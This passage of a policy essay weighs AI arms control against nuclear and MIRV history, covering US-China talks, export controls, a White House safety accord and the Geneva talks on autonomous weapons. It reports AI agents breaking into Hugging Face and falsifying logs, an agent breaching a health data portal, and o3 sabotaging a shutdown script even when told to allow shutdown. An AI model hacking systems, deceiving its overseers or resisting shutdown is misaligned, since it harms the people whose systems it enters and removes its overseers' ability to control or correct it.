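| AI research without people | AI does a growing share, under supervision | Large data centres, but not what the chips are doing |

None of these has a stage as revealing as a MIRV flight test, so acting early would not make verification easy in the way it might have in 1969. Early action would be more useful for keeping armed forces and companies from becoming dependent on the technology.

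### The case for acting early

Shaw, Herzog and Potter call for "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint before a technology takes a military form or becomes hard to restrict. They argue that restraint becomes harder once a company releases a model, nuclear planners adopt it or biological laboratories build it into their work. Potter is the political scientist who in 1977 disputed the claim that it was too late to ban land-based MIRVs.

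They propose a permanent forum rather than a treaty, so that AI companies, governments and weapons experts can agree on standards, because each group sees only part of the problem. More than 100 people attended the first meeting at Pacific Grove, California, in April 2026. The organisers then published seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control. They plan a second meeting for April 2027.

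Shaw and colleagues doubt that existing treaties can adapt quickly enough. At the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

Their model is a 1975 conference at the same site, where biologists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The precedent is encouraging, but most of those scientists worked at universities and relied on public money, so the American government could make safety rules a condition of its grants. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and governments have less control over them.

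Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also called for early action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but if it slows down alone, it may lose its place to a competitor.

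Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040, would require a different kind of early action. The United States and China would have to know where nearly all AI chips were before the pause began, so a government that wanted this option in 2035 would need to start tracking them years earlier.

Campaigners make a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published ahead of a November conference in Geneva, urged governments to start negotiating a treaty before these weapons became entrenched in military practice.

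### Can governments cap a general-purpose technology?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think arms control is the wrong tool. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and governments can cap. The same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change between one task and the next. (Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the essay that contains this argument, according to a note by the authors, who edited it.)

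A cap on "AI" would make little sense, but governments can limit particular uses, or inputs such as chips. States agreed to ban chemical weapons even though many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. AI is a harder case because it is much more widely used, which puts it in the category of technologies for which Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and skilled people. Many of the records useful for this policy would also be useful for a treaty. If officials can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can already do much of what verifying a limit on chips requires. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review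 found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

Leaks matter less to their policy than to a treaty, though. Export controls that stop most chips still slow China down. A treaty with the same leaks might leave the country that complied worse off than if it had never signed.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and ignore it, while American courts hold American companies to its terms. They cite Germany's violations of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's very poor record of compliance.

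By their own account, other countries knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have solved that problem. Governments that agree to limits on AI therefore need to decide in advance how they would respond to a violation, and choose a response they would carry out.

Soviet compliance varied by treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme in laboratories that other countries could not inspect. It did keep to SALT II's limit on MIRVed ICBMs, which the Americans could check from outside the country. That limit may have partly suited Soviet plans, but the difference suggests that Soviet leaders were also more careful to comply when they expected violations to be caught.

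Dodge and Hochberg have good reason to distrust a promise about AI in a military command post, because it would resemble the biological case. A limit on large data centres would be somewhat closer to the missile case.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1964, and it refused a freeze. They could reply that China, unlike the Soviet Union, expects to get away with cheating. The United States could test this by offering limits with demanding inspections. A country that planned to cheat would probably refuse them, though a country that only wanted to protect its military secrets might refuse them too.

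### The fear of giving up a lead

Many American officials see no reason to slow down while the United States is ahead. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, says that it must stay ahead because its best defence against dangerous Chinese models is better American ones. Trump put it more simply, according to Frudd: "whoever wins SI wins." (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

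The United States made a similar choice about MIRVs, and its silos became less safe once the Soviet Union had them too.

Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and related technology halves every five to ten years. At that rate, 29 to 54 per cent of it would remain after nine years, around the start of the pause in Plan A. An American government that wanted concessions in return for slowing down would therefore have more to offer now than in 2035. But China might be more willing to accept a freeze in 2035, when it would give up less by stopping. For both sides to agree, the United States would have to make its offer before China caught up, on terms that did not leave China permanently behind.

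The comparison with MIRVs fails if AI begins to do most AI research. If the leading country's models improved their successors faster than a rival's did, the leader might pull further ahead instead of losing its lead. The follower would then have more reason to want a limit, but the leader would also have more reason to refuse one. If Trump is right that the winner takes everything, the follower would have strong reasons to steal models, sabotage data centres or threaten war.

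### Waiting for evidence or for an alarm

Governments may also want to wait because they do not yet know which AI capabilities will prove most dangerous, and a limit set now might forbid the wrong ones. Better verification tools may appear, as satellites did between 1960 and 1972.

A serious accident could also persuade governments that now disagree. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed the partial test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, likewise expects fatal mistakes with military AI to continue until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. He does not recommend waiting for that, and wants researchers to work out beforehand how AI errors might start or widen a war.

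Waiting led to a looser limit on missiles in the Cold War, because the superpowers froze them in 1972 at a far higher level than the Americans had proposed in 1964. An alarming event can also make a country speed up its weapons work, as when the Soviet atomic test of 1949 pushed Truman towards the hydrogen bomb.

At least one alarming AI incident has already happened. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Some people concluded that countries need to warn one another about such incidents, while others, like Bessent, conclude from AI attacks that American companies must stay ahead. A worse accident might produce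 the same disagreement, particularly if each government blamed the other.

### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

People on both sides of this debate argue from nuclear history. Shaw and colleagues hope their meetings will resemble the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear dangers. Dodge and Hochberg compare Chinese proposals for AI cooperation with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes helped weapons programmes. That is a fair warning about agreements to share technology, but countries could limit how they train or use AI without sharing technology.

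The comparison is most misleading about ownership. In 1946 the American government owned Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and could have offered to close them. Private companies build frontier AI, so a president who agreed to a limit would have to persuade or compel them to comply. Defence contractors would have lost some orders under a MIRV ban, but a halt to frontier AI could hurt a large part of the stock market. Trump has said he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

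Shaw and colleagues say that several leading AI companies support their process, but that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. This is a problem for governments too, because officials may depend on these companies to tell them what a new model can do.

Private ownership can also make restraint quicker. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public, without needing a treaty, because hackers could have exploited it. Dodge and Hochberg reply that this only delayed the spread of the capability. They are probably right, since competitors were working on similar models, but a delay can still give software companies time to fix weaknesses.

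Nuclear weapons also do not act on their own. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The tests were artificial and newer models have since replaced o3, but Dodge and Hochberg take the results as a sign that controlling the spread of advanced AI is extremely important. Their policy of denying technology to rivals would do nothing about an American model that escaped control in America. The United States and China both want to avoid such an accident, whichever of them is ahead, so they may find it easier to agree on preventing accidents than on the balance of power.

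### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations in New York, as 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported. Later that month the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements.

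The channel has no published rules yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share.

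The next round was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 4 December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI must remain under human control.

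In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more but is much vaguer. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major military action, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. An officer who approves every recommendation on a screen within seconds takes part in the decision but may not control it.

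Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The United States is therefore talking to China about AI risks while trying to slow Chinese AI down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the limit of what US-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up.

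Other contacts have improved. The US and Chinese militaries met in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal safety controls, and no court can enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and set some dates. By the end of December, each will set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027 they are supposed to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have independent board committees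 review their compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which could prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. The published commitments do not restrict how capable models may become or how fast companies develop them. Auditors may still gain experience useful for verifying a later agreement, but only at American companies.

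### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans blinding lasers, began meeting in Geneva on 16 November. Their expert group had agreed in September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, and any one of the three could block them because the convention works by consensus.

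The UN talks on autonomous weapons ran into the early morning of 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to spend another two years drafting an international instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that "an opportunity has been missed".

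The failure to ban autonomous weapons was probably not a lost opportunity in the strict sense, because three of the countries that make them would not have accepted a treaty. More than a decade of talks had produced a definition but had not changed those countries' positions. Countries that want a ban could negotiate one among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the armed forces most likely to use them.

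Verification would also be difficult, because a software change could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. The longer armies rely on these weapons, the less willing they will be to give them up, so two more years of talks may well make a treaty harder to reach, even though one could not have been agreed in November.

### What governments could seek first

Early limits are safest when governments can easily undo them. A law that requires AI companies to report serious incidents places little burden on them, and legislators can repeal it if it proves useless. Governments can also start recording who owns new AI chips before deciding whether to restrict the chips. Both measures would help with a later agreement, and ownership records are much harder to compile retroactively.

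The United States and China could also put in writing what their presidents said in Shenzhen, beginning with nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify a promise to keep AI from deciding on a launch, but neither country would give up much by making one, since generals have little desire to hand over that decision. The promise might also discourage officials from gradually coming to depend on software.

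Neither government appears ready to accept a pause or a cap on frontier AI, and the tools for verifying compliance are unfinished. There is a good case for developing those tools now, but a much weaker one for demanding an immediate treaty.

However, this gradual approach could weaken public demand for stronger limits, as the partial test ban of 1963 weakened demand for a complete ban. This could happen if the White House accord and the incident channel lead voters to believe that governments have already dealt with the problem.
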